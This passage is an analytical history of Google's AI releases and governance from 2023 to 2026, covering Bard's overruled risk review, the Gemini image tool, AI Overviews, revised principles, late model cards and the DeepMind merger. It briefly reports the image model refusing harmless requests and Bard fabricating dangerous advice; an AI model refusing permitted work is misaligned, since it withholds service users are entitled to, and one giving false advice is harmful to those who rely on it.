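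Other employees thought the process was too strict. Some complained that Google never turned its best technology into products because it feared bad publicity if a model showed bias. But four weeks before ChatGPT came out, the senior Google researcher Zoubin Ghahramani said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI content without any controls, according to Fortune.

### The green lane

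On 11 January 2023 *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023) presented Google's most detailed account yet of its reviews. Marian Croak led the company's work on responsible AI, and Jen Gennai ran its responsible innovation team. On 20 January The New York Times reported that the slides listing Google's planned AI products also contained plans to change the reviews.

According to the slides, Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve new AI more quickly. Teams building AI would also find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take when releasing a product.

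The slides set a higher standard for the planned search chatbot than for other products. For the chatbot, Google's priorities were accurate facts, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products, Google would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it, for example by blocking certain words. Its own analysis had found that its tools for spotting hateful, sexual or violent content did worse than people did, and worse than OpenAI reported for its tools.

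Google's spokeswoman Lily Lin replied that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe, and was considering the wider effects on society. Pichai later said that Google was only removing bottlenecks. That fits the fast track, since a company can speed up its reviews without changing what it checks, but it doesn't fit a plan to accept more risk. These were plans in a slide deck, however, and The New York Times noted that their consequences were not yet clear.

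Some researchers made a respectable case for releasing products sooner. They held that once developers had dealt with a chatbot's predictable harms, they could find the real ones only by letting the public use it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, pointed out that OpenAI had spent two years collecting corrections from a crowd of users. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed excessive caution for the poor reception of his company's chatbot, BlenderBot, which he said was boring "because it was made safe".

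### The risk assessment of Bard

Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (April 2023) made the most serious charges, a month after Bard opened to the public. It drew on interviews with 18 current and former employees and on internal documents.

Screenshots showed what some employees wrote after testing Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have ended in a crash. A third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

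Google didn't deny that Bard made things up. Pichai had told the American television programme 60 Minutes that same week that such errors were expected and that no one in the field had solved the problem, as Fordyce and Murray (2023) reported in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The comments also came from testing, which is meant to find bad answers. A few alarming screenshots from some 80,000 testers can't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice, or whether the version Google released still gave it.

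The charge about the risk assessment is harder to answer. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted an evaluation in which they judged Bard potentially harmful and unfit for release. People with knowledge of the events told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Google released Bard soon afterwards.

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of possible risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders approved a "limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

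The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but Gennai did not dispute in her statement that her reviewers had thought Bard unready. The 2018 procedure also called for sending hard cases to senior executives, so Google may well have followed its own rules. Under those rules, reviewers could advise against a launch, but the final say belonged to leaders who also wanted a product.

Google limited Bard's launch at first but dropped the waiting list within two months, while still labeling the product an "experiment". Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults as long as the company called it an experiment.

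Bloomberg also reported that in a December 2022 meeting, Gennai told the responsible innovation group it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products in several categories before launch. Child safety still required 100%, but on fairness, she said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". The article doesn't include a reply from her or explain what the percentages measured. Her remark is still the best available evidence that the hurry changed the standard, because she led the review team and linked the compromise to faster releases.

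Ethics staff said their managers had told them not to hinder the new AI tools or try to stop them. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel responded that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. Those layoffs were company-wide, so the losses are weak evidence that Google singled the team out.

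The 18 employees were not a random sample, and people unhappy with an employer have more reason to talk to reporters. But not all of them condemned the change. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who worked on Meena, said he saw some positive effects. Another former employee recalled that before the code red, Google's engineers struggled to get access to the company's best models and often tested ideas on other companies' systems.

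### Where the slogan came from

On 16 January 2023, four days before the report on the green lane, Manyika, Dean, Hassabis, Croak and Pichai signed *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a public letter in which they said Google was developing AI "boldly and responsibly". De Vynck, who profiled Manyika for The Washington Post later that year, traced the slogan to a January blog post and to discussions going back months among a small group of executives that included all five signatories. Hassabis therefore helped to shape the slogan before he ran Google's combined AI laboratory. The discussions may have begun before ChatGPT came out, in which case Google did not invent the phrase simply to justify its response.

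The phrase spread quickly. Pichai's announcement of Bard on 6 February had a section headed "Bold and responsible". When Google merged its two AI laboratories in April, Pichai told employees that the new unit would ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). He also promised them that the merger would significantly accelerate Google's progress.

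Manyika acknowledged the difficulty at Google's developer conference on 10 May 2023. He wrote in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (Manyika, 2023) that there was a "natural tension" between "bold" and "responsible", but that Google could embrace it productively, and that in the long term a company could be bold only if it was responsible from the start. His example was Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubbed a video into another language in the speaker's own voice and adjusted the lip movements to match. Because people could use it to fake speeches, Google offered it only to authorised partners.

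Google limited that release out of caution, much as it had with LaMDA, but opened Bard to most of the world on the same day. Manyika's principle doesn't explain why only one product deserved a restricted release, although the danger of a convincing fake video is easier to see than the danger of a wrong answer.

He later told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". It meant benefiting everybody and doing useful things. He pointed out that Google had launched Bard with an older, better-tested model instead of a more powerful one. This is a fair point about Bard, but his definition removes the tension he had described in May, because hardly anyone would expect being useful to conflict with being responsible. The conflict arises when less testing would get a useful product to people sooner.

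Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher and former visiting researcher at Google, said the phrase "just sounds like a slogan". Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society objected that Google's products, including Bard, were already causing harm. A Washington Post investigation had found that several chatbots, including Bard, recommended dangerous ways to lose weight, such as tapeworms.

Pichai defended the approach in the Financial Times in May 2023. Slashdot's *Google CEO* quotes him as writing that some people had tried to reduce the moment to a competitive race, but that "the race to build AI responsibly" mattered more. In June he gave Bloomberg an example of what this required in search. Parents ask Google how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old, he said, and there was "no room to get that wrong", as PYMNTS reported. He was still urging people to develop AI "boldly and responsibly"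 in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026).

The slogan "bold and responsible" includes no rule for what a team should do when it can't be both. Google's later releases are more informative, because each required a decision about when a product was ready.

### The Gemini image generator

At the start of February 2024, Google let its chatbot, which it was renaming from Bard to Gemini, generate images of people. The feature used Imagen 2, a successor to the system that Google's reviewers had kept from the public in 2022. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope received pictures of women or people of colour, and that the tool sometimes would not depict white people. Within three weeks of the launch, Google switched off images of people.

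Raghavan, the head of search, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had adjusted the tool to avoid the known faults of image generators and to show a range of people for requests such as a picture of football players. It had not accounted for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

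The 2022 reviewers had found that Imagen favoured lighter skin, and Google's remedy overcorrected. Google had taken a known bias seriously but hadn't checked the correction well enough, so the failure is a poor example of a company ignoring ethics to move fast. A tester who asked for a picture of a pope or a Viking could have found the problem in minutes. Raghavan did not say what testing Google had done before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody tried such requests or somebody did and Google didn't act on the warning.

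Pichai told staff that the tool's responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, "improved launch processes" and more testing by people who deliberately try to make a system fail, according to a memo that NPR (2024) reviewed.

Some of this followed in April, when Pichai announced a reorganisation in *Building for our AI future*. Google moved the responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, closer to the people building the models. It had already moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety. It was also standardising launch requirements for AI features, which suggests that these still differed between teams almost six years after Google adopted its principles. Pichai presented the whole reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. Working closely with the model builders may help safety researchers find faults early, but the move also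 puts them under managers who are responsible for releasing the models.

### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd examples. One recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza. Others suggested cooking spaghetti with gasoline or stated that the United States had had a Muslim president. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that the feature was advising people to eat between one and three rocks a day.

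The advice about rocks came from a joke in the satirical newspaper The Onion, which a geological software company had republished online. In *AI Overviews*, Google explained that almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before, so there was little serious material on the subject. The glue came from a discussion forum. Google had designed the feature to report only what leading search results supported, and in these cases it repeated a page it had found. A model linked to the web has sources but can still fail to recognise a joke. Bard's error about the Webb telescope may also have started with a real page, which the model misread.

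Google had tested AI Overviews before launch with deliberate attacks, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic. A sample of typical searches gives a good estimate of how often a product fails, but it will seldom include a question that hardly anyone asks. Once the feature had millions of users, they could find those questions quickly, and some deliberately looked for them.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, drew less on satire and on forums where advice could mislead, and tightened the rules for health searches. It also complained, with some reason, that many of the most alarming screenshots were fakes. It reported breaches of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material and doesn't measure how often summaries were wrong.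 Google gave no number for accuracy, saying only that AI Overviews did about as well as featured snippets, the short extracts it already displayed above search results.

The problems with AI Overviews suggest that haste alone does not explain Google's failures. Google had announced a trial version of AI summaries in search a year earlier, and the January 2023 slides had set the strictest standard for search. The feature still failed on the kind of question that even a long trial with willing users might have missed.

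### Whether the deadline caused the failures

Google's record before ChatGPT is the closest available evidence of how its launches would have gone without competition from OpenAI, and it includes serious failures. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. Bloomberg reported that three years later Google had still not fixed the underlying technology and had instead blocked searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey".

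Counting Google's AI failures before and after ChatGPT would not show whether its reviews got worse, because Google also released far more AI that generates text and images after 2022, and to far more people. The public would have seen more mistakes even if the reviews had stayed just as good. A fair comparison would have to account for the number of products and uses, and nobody outside Google has those figures.

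The evidence about Bard is better because it concerns the decision to launch. Gennai linked lower fairness scores to faster releases, and Google launched Bard after her reviewers advised against it. There is no comparable inside account for the image generator or AI Overviews. Their failures are consistent with rushed review, but also with ordinary review of a technology whose faults are hard to predict. Even for Bard, the reviewers might have been too cautious. Their evaluation has never been published, so outsiders can't compare the harms they predicted with what happened.

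### The revised AI Principles

In February 2025, Google changed the AI principles that its reviewers worked from. Until then it had promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms". The new principles dropped both pledges and the rest of the list of applications that Google would not pursue. Three headings replaced the seven objectives, and the first two, "bold innovation" and "responsible development and deployment", echoed the 2023 slogan.

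Manyika and Hassabis announced the change together. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also argued that companies and governments sharing those values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

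Human Rights Watch objected that an industry leader was abandoning red lines it had set for itself, and saw the change as proof that voluntary principles can't replace law. Mitchell, who formerly co-led the Ethical AI team, said Google would probably now work directly on technology that could kill people.

The company's reasons explain why it might want to work with democratic governments on security, but they don't show that the old pledges prevented this. The weapons pledge allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. The surveillance pledge applied only to tools that broke international norms, and in 2022 Google was testing a procedure for deciding which ones did. Google said the reviewers considered what a tool was for, who would use it and which safeguards could limit the harm.

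Before the revision, large benefits could justify a risky product but not a weapon. Reviewers now judge whether the likely benefits of any project, including weapons, substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. This gives Google more freedom to take on a defence project that most people would consider reasonable, but it also gives a reviewer who opposes a project a weaker basis for objecting. The dispute over Bard showed that a reviewer's judgement could carry little weight when senior leaders disagreed.

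### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A few weeks after the revision, Google faced a complaint about what it told the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how the company built and tested it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists several promises Google had made about such documents. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish safety reports for major new models that went beyond the state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and about any part governments and other outsiders played in them.

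On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, called the documentation "meager". Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that experts found it hard to judge the model's risks from the document. A longer report followed in late June.

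In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI published the letter. The signatories asked Google to commit to a timetable for future safety reports and to name the outside bodies that tested each model.

Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported in April. In August, Google added that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. When asked about this in the spring, it had not answered.

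The dispute was largely about when a model counts as released. Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, and it planned the full report for after the whole 2.5 series became generally available. Its critics counted a model as released once the public could use it, and the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment that way. The critics' definition makes more sense for a safety report, since a model can do the same harm whatever its maker calls it. Google had used the word "experiment" in 2023 to warn users about Bard's faults, but by 2025 a similar label helped determine how long users had to wait for an account of the testing.

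Google may still have run the tests, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, complained that without a model card nobody outside the company could know. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed growing pressure on companies to be first. OpenAI also published the safety document for its Deep Research tool weeks late and announced that it would publish none for GPT-4.1, while Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. This fits Wachter's explanation, but the promises were voluntary and companies faced no penalty for breaking them, so they might have neglected them even without close rivals.

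### Documentation in late 2026

Google now publishes model cards routinely. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed 16 cards for Gemini models dated between 19 February and 5 November of that year, about one every two and a half weeks. One of them, dated 13 October, covers Gemini 4 Argon. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day Google released that model, so Google was able to publish a card on time for a major launch.

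The list doesn't show how often it did so, because it dates each card by its latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card is dated 27 June 2025, for example, but the first version came out in April and was late.

Google DeepMind introduced a separate procedure for the gravest risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024 and had revised it twice by September 2025. The framework defines levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels, and a model that reaches one needs additional safeguards and a documented safety case before release. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and extended the reviews to some large-scale uses inside Google. The framework is more specific than the AI Principles about what should trigger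 action, but it would not have stopped the image generator or the advice about rocks, because both fell far below its thresholds.

The ordinary reviews still handle everyday faults. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarises a recent company report that describes several layers of oversight across a product's life, including automated attacks and expert reviewers to look for harms. Google is describing its own work here, as it was in its 2018 and 2022 accounts of review. The list of model cards still reflects the exception at the centre of the 2025 dispute. It has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only".

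## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

For nine years after buying DeepMind, Google funded two AI laboratories that had different managers and increasingly built the same kind of model. Pichai merged them on 20 April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis, who until then had run a research laboratory that wanted more independence from Google, became responsible for the models that Google's products would depend on.

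### DeepMind's independence after 2014

Google paid around $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to Cai's Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Hassabis continued to run it from London. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, a 2023 interview for The Verge, he told Nilay Patel that the terms of the sale had given DeepMind its own remit to do research towards AGI and use AI to speed up scientific discovery. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Brain stayed inside Google and DeepMind became a separate Alphabet company.

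DeepMind still did some work for Google. Its applied team turned research into product features, and Hassabis said one of its early systems cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by nearly 30%. But Alphabet never asked DeepMind to become a business in its own right, as it expected its other experimental companies to do.

As part of the deal, Google had also promised an ethics board to make sure people used the technology fairly. Neither company ever made clear who sat on the board or what it could do. According to The Verge's May 2021 article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Economist reported in 2019 that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created.

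The article summarised an investigation by Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal into what DeepMind's founders had wanted instead. They had spent years negotiating for more autonomy and had suggested, among other things, giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said the founders believed that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, which was about as much as Google had paid for the company.

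Fudzilla (2021), again citing unnamed sources, reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over. He also said that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. His co-founder Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, sat on that board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join it.

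DeepMind said publicly that it had explored various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy". That was probably true of its daily work, but Alphabet could take the autonomy away. If DeepMind had been structured as a nonprofit, Pichai might have needed other people's consent to merge it into Google two years later. As far as is known, he faced no such obstacle.

### Why two laboratories became a handicap

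By 2022 both laboratories were building large language models. Brain had LaMDA and PaLM, while DeepMind had Chinchilla and Sparrow. Jeff Dean was helping to direct PaLM and Pathways, a project to build one model that could do many tasks. Oriol Vinyals was leading work on general-purpose models at DeepMind.

Ten years earlier, having two separate AI labs would hardly have mattered. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's long-serving head of research, recalled in 2026 that AI research used to be more academic, and that exploring ideas mattered more than how a company organised its teams. Small groups could try different things cheaply, and Google lost little if two of them had the same idea. But training a large language model requires thousands of chips for weeks or months, along with specialists in data, software and hardware.

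DeepMind's work on Chinchilla gives a rough idea of how much keeping the two laboratories separate set Google back. It found that the best size for a model, and the best amount of text to train it on, each grow roughly with the square root of computing power. If two laboratories each had half the chips, each could train a model about 30% smaller than a single laboratory could, on about 30% less text. That would be a real but not crippling disadvantage. But the two would also run many of the same preliminary experiments, and each would lack some of the other's best ideas.

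Hassabis later made the same argument in stronger terms, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning attempts to build the most capable models in the world (Fortune, 2026). He had sold DeepMind to Google because, as he told Patel, it had the most computers in the world. But Google also needed those computers for search, YouTube and its cloud customers, and had to divide the rest between two models, while a smaller rival could put most of its chips into one.

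Software and distance made it harder to share the work. In *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*, a 2023 report for The Information, Victor described two teams with "distinct cultures and code" that had to settle differences over everything from programming to remote work. If two laboratories train their models with different software, engineers may have to rewrite an improvement from one before the other can use it. London is also eight hours ahead of California, so the teams' ordinary working days barely overlapped.

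Hassabis was inconsistent about how much the two laboratories' cultures differed. When Patel asked why Google had kept the laboratories apart, Hassabis said their cultures and remits were "quite different". Later in the interview, when Patel raised reports of a culture clash, Hassabis said the two were much more alike than outsiders had reported and that the merger had been surprisingly smooth. He was two months into combining the staffs and had good reason to play down any friction.

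### How Gemini began

The joint model came before the laboratories merged. In May 2026 the leaders of Gemini discussed its origins in a conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Dean said he had written a half-page memo arguing that it was silly for Google to split its computing power and best ideas among teams that weren't really working together. He wanted them to build a single model. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two groups.

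Vinyals said he believed the work had started in early 2023. Messages from Google's leaders on the day of the merger fit his recollection. Pichai said Dean's first new project would be leading work on a series of powerful models that would handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had already been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". The two laboratories had therefore begun to cooperate while they were still managed separately, and the merger put most of the people involved under one manager, who could settle disputes over staff and chips.

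If Gemini started in early 2023, it began during the code red. But Dean gave no date for his memo, and he and Vinyals had both been working on general-purpose models before the project began. If Dean wrote the memo before December 2022, ChatGPT gave Google's leaders a reason to act on an argument they had already heard. If he wrote it later, the argument itself may have been part of Google's response to ChatGPT. Dean said in the same conversation that Google should probably release the memo, which could show when he wrote it.

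### The announcement of 20 April 2023

In a message to employees, Pichai announced that the Brain team would leave Google Research, the company's wider research division, and join DeepMind in a new unit, Google DeepMind. Manyika took over Google Research, which kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind, with the job of developing Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems" for the next generation of its products.

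Dean became the company's chief scientist and reported to Pichai. He would advise both Google Research and Google DeepMind and lead the most important technical projects, beginning with Gemini. Pichai called this an "elevated role", but two unnamed people told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), that Dean was moving out of management. Both descriptions hold up, since Dean gave up a large division and gained the company's most important AI project. However, Google chose Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, which it had bought, over Dean, who had built Google Brain, to run the combined laboratory.

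Hassabis described the rest of the structure in his message, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023). Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership under Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research. Kavukcuoglu was therefore in charge of much of the research from the start, three years before he took over the whole unit.

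Pichai and Hassabis both cited the quickening pace of AI as background, but neither mentioned ChatGPT, OpenAI or any other competitor. Pichai expected a single team backed by Google's computing power to move faster. Hassabis wrote of greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. He also told staff that they had a chance to improve the lives of billions of people through products, a very different aim from DeepMind's remit in 2014.

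Both men also promised greater safety and used the slogan "bold and responsible", but neither explained how a merger would make AI safer. The responsible AI researchers stayed in Google Research, outside the unit that built Google's most powerful models, for that unit's first year, although DeepMind had safety researchers of its own.

Reporters described the merger as an attempt to catch up. Victor wrote that Pichai wanted to match and then surpass OpenAI, and that hundreds of people were scrambling to release Gemini that autumn. According to Fortune, Bloomberg had reported the day before the announcement that the rush to release AI products had left some employees demoralised. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the public sequence of events.

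Hassabis accepted that sequence when Patel put it to him, but called the merger a more "indirect" result of ChatGPT. He said the public's enthusiasm had confirmed that language models were mature enough for use outside the laboratory, which called for a different approach to research and products. He also denied that Pichai had simply ordered the merger, and described a conversation among the leaders of the groups involved.

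He was more direct in a podcast in April 2026. *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup* reports his explanation that Google had caught up with its rivals by pooling its AI resources and working with a startup's focus and pace. Duplicating models and dividing chips between two laboratories was wasteful, which was a good reason to merge even without ChatGPT. But Google had tolerated this waste throughout 2022 and merged the laboratories less than five months after ChatGPT came out, so competition is the most likely reason for the timing.

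### From research laboratory to product division

Hassabis expected to have a unified organisation by the end of summer 2023. Google released the first Gemini models that December, a little over seven months after the merger. Some of the old duplication remained, as groups in Google Research were still building models. Pichai moved all of that work into Google DeepMind in April 2024.

Pichai said the merger was meant to concentrate the development that needed the most computing power in one place. Google's product teams would also have a single point of contact when they wanted a model. Google Research kept a narrower mandate covering computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Pichai had also combined the teams that maintained Google's machine-learning infrastructure, partly to allocate the company's chips more sensibly.

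In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, the chatbot formerly called Bard, into Google DeepMind. Sissie Hsiao, who had built Bard in a hundred days, began reporting to Hassabis. The laboratory had previously supplied models to a separate chatbot team, but now it was also responsible for the app that hundreds of millions of people used on their phones.

Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, wrote that a laboratory that had worked for years without pressure to add to Google's profits was now central to transforming the company's core products. This overstates DeepMind's earlier freedom. Reporters had described Google pressing it to commercialise its work well before 2021, and its applied team existed for that purpose. The claim that DeepMind is now central to Google's products is easier to defend, since Hassabis called the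 unit Google's "engine room" and compared it to a nuclear power plant plugged into Search, YouTube and Chrome.

Google said in May 2026 that 900 million people regularly used its chatbot, more than double the number a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). By August the figure had passed 950 million a month. Gemini models also generated the AI Overviews in search and powered AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot.

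This success brought back the shortage of chips that the merger was meant to relieve. Google's two laboratories had competed with each other for chips in 2022, and by 2026 the combined laboratory had to divide its chips between research and products. A chip can't train the next model while it is answering users' questions. Hassabis told Albergotti that in an era of "full commercialization" a company had to balance serving its users with training new systems.

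Hassabis had been optimistic about this arrangement in 2023. He told Patel that a useful assistant and AGI would both need memory, planning and reasoning, so product work and research would help each other. He also expected millions of users to show researchers what their systems got wrong. The argument is sound for those abilities, but it applies less well to research with no obvious use in a chatbot or search engine, which has to compete for the same chips and managers' attention.

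### The leadership change of 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and advise Google DeepMind's leaders on models and research. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages he and Pichai sent to employees that day.

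Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He became responsible for Gemini model development, long-term AI research, the Gemini app, and the teams that serve outside developers. He had joined DeepMind 13 years earlier and started its deep learning team. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not become chief executive. The chief executive title, which Hassabis had held since the merger, disappeared.

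Dean left Google the same day, after 27 years. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another prominent Google engineer, were starting a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Google invested in it and agreed to supply it with computing power. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions against its own best financial interest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* interpreted this as more freedom to work on scientific discoveries. DeepMind's founders had earlier asked Google for a structure that also put something ahead of profit.

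Pichai's message named only Dean and Ghemawat. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reported that the website of their start-up, Discovery Loop, also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, as founders. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini together, so Kavukcuoglu lost both of its technical leaders on the day he took charge.

Noam Shazeer, who led Gemini with Dean and Vinyals, had already left for OpenAI in June 2026. He had first left Google in 2021 because it would not release his chatbot, and returned in 2024 in a deal that cost Google billions of dollars. The same week Shazeer left for OpenAI, John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went there.

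#### The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing in August, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. She counted three missed deadlines but gave dates for only two.

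Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, beat its rivals so clearly that OpenAI declared its own code red. By August 2026, the strongest model Google had released, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

Three unnamed Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not given enough priority to AI that writes code. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot, while its rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. If that is right, Google's focus on responding to ChatGPT delayed its work on coding and agents. A Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve in both areas and said that its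 teams were working on them. Unnamed company sources told Axios that low morale also partly explained the delay.

The employees Nolan interviewed gave several reasons for the departures. Rivals were offering a lot of money, and some engineers wanted shares in AI companies that were about to go public. Others were frustrated at being behind or exhausted, and one engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time. These reasons have little to do with who ran the laboratory. Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay.

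Defence work caused a separate dispute. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. In May some of the London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which grew out of their anger at Google's decision in 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June over the Pentagon deal. Some employees were now seeking a say, five years after the founders failed to win formal limits on Google's control.

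#### Promotion or loss of control

Pichai and Hassabis presented the new role as one that Hassabis wanted. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis put his "full attention" on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he had decided to make time for "the big picture". He also said he would do more at Isomorphic, because he had always thought improving human health should be the most important use of AI.

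He wrote in his message that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while", which suggests that the change was gradual. According to Tech Brew, the technology reporter Alex Heath also said that Hassabis had begun to step back earlier and that people inside Google were not surprised. Nolan, however, reported that staff in the London office were shocked. Heath and Nolan may have spoken to different people, and employees who had noticed Hassabis stepping back could still have been startled by the announcement.

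Other employees thought Hassabis was losing control. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the laboratory was losing some of its separate identity. One said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Another complained that he was rarely seen near the Gemini team, unlike Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI. All three spoke anonymously, and the laboratory had just had a bad few months.

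Google disputed nearly all of this. Its spokesperson said power was not shifting to Mountain View, Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and freedom in its research. The spokesperson also said Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

Cai found some support for a commercial motive. A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told him that senior leaders in Google's cloud division welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment and expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. Reuters had reported a year earlier that some people who had worked with Hassabis thought he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Three of them said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective. His allies inside the company denied that he neglected the business, and the growth of the Gemini app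 while he was responsible for it is some evidence for their view.

Hassabis lost control of the teams responsible for the models, the research and the app, whatever his reasons and however much he welcomed the change. The firmest evidence comes from an Alphabet spokesperson, who told Reuters that he would have few direct reports. Kavukcuoglu controls all three areas and reports to Pichai, not to Hassabis, who can only advise him.

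It is much less certain whether he gave it up freely. His belief that AGI was near could explain the decision, but it could equally have been a reason to keep hold of the laboratory that was trying to build it. Alphabet would not say what led to the changes or why they came on the same day as Dean's departure. Its shares fell 4% or 5% on the news, depending on the report.

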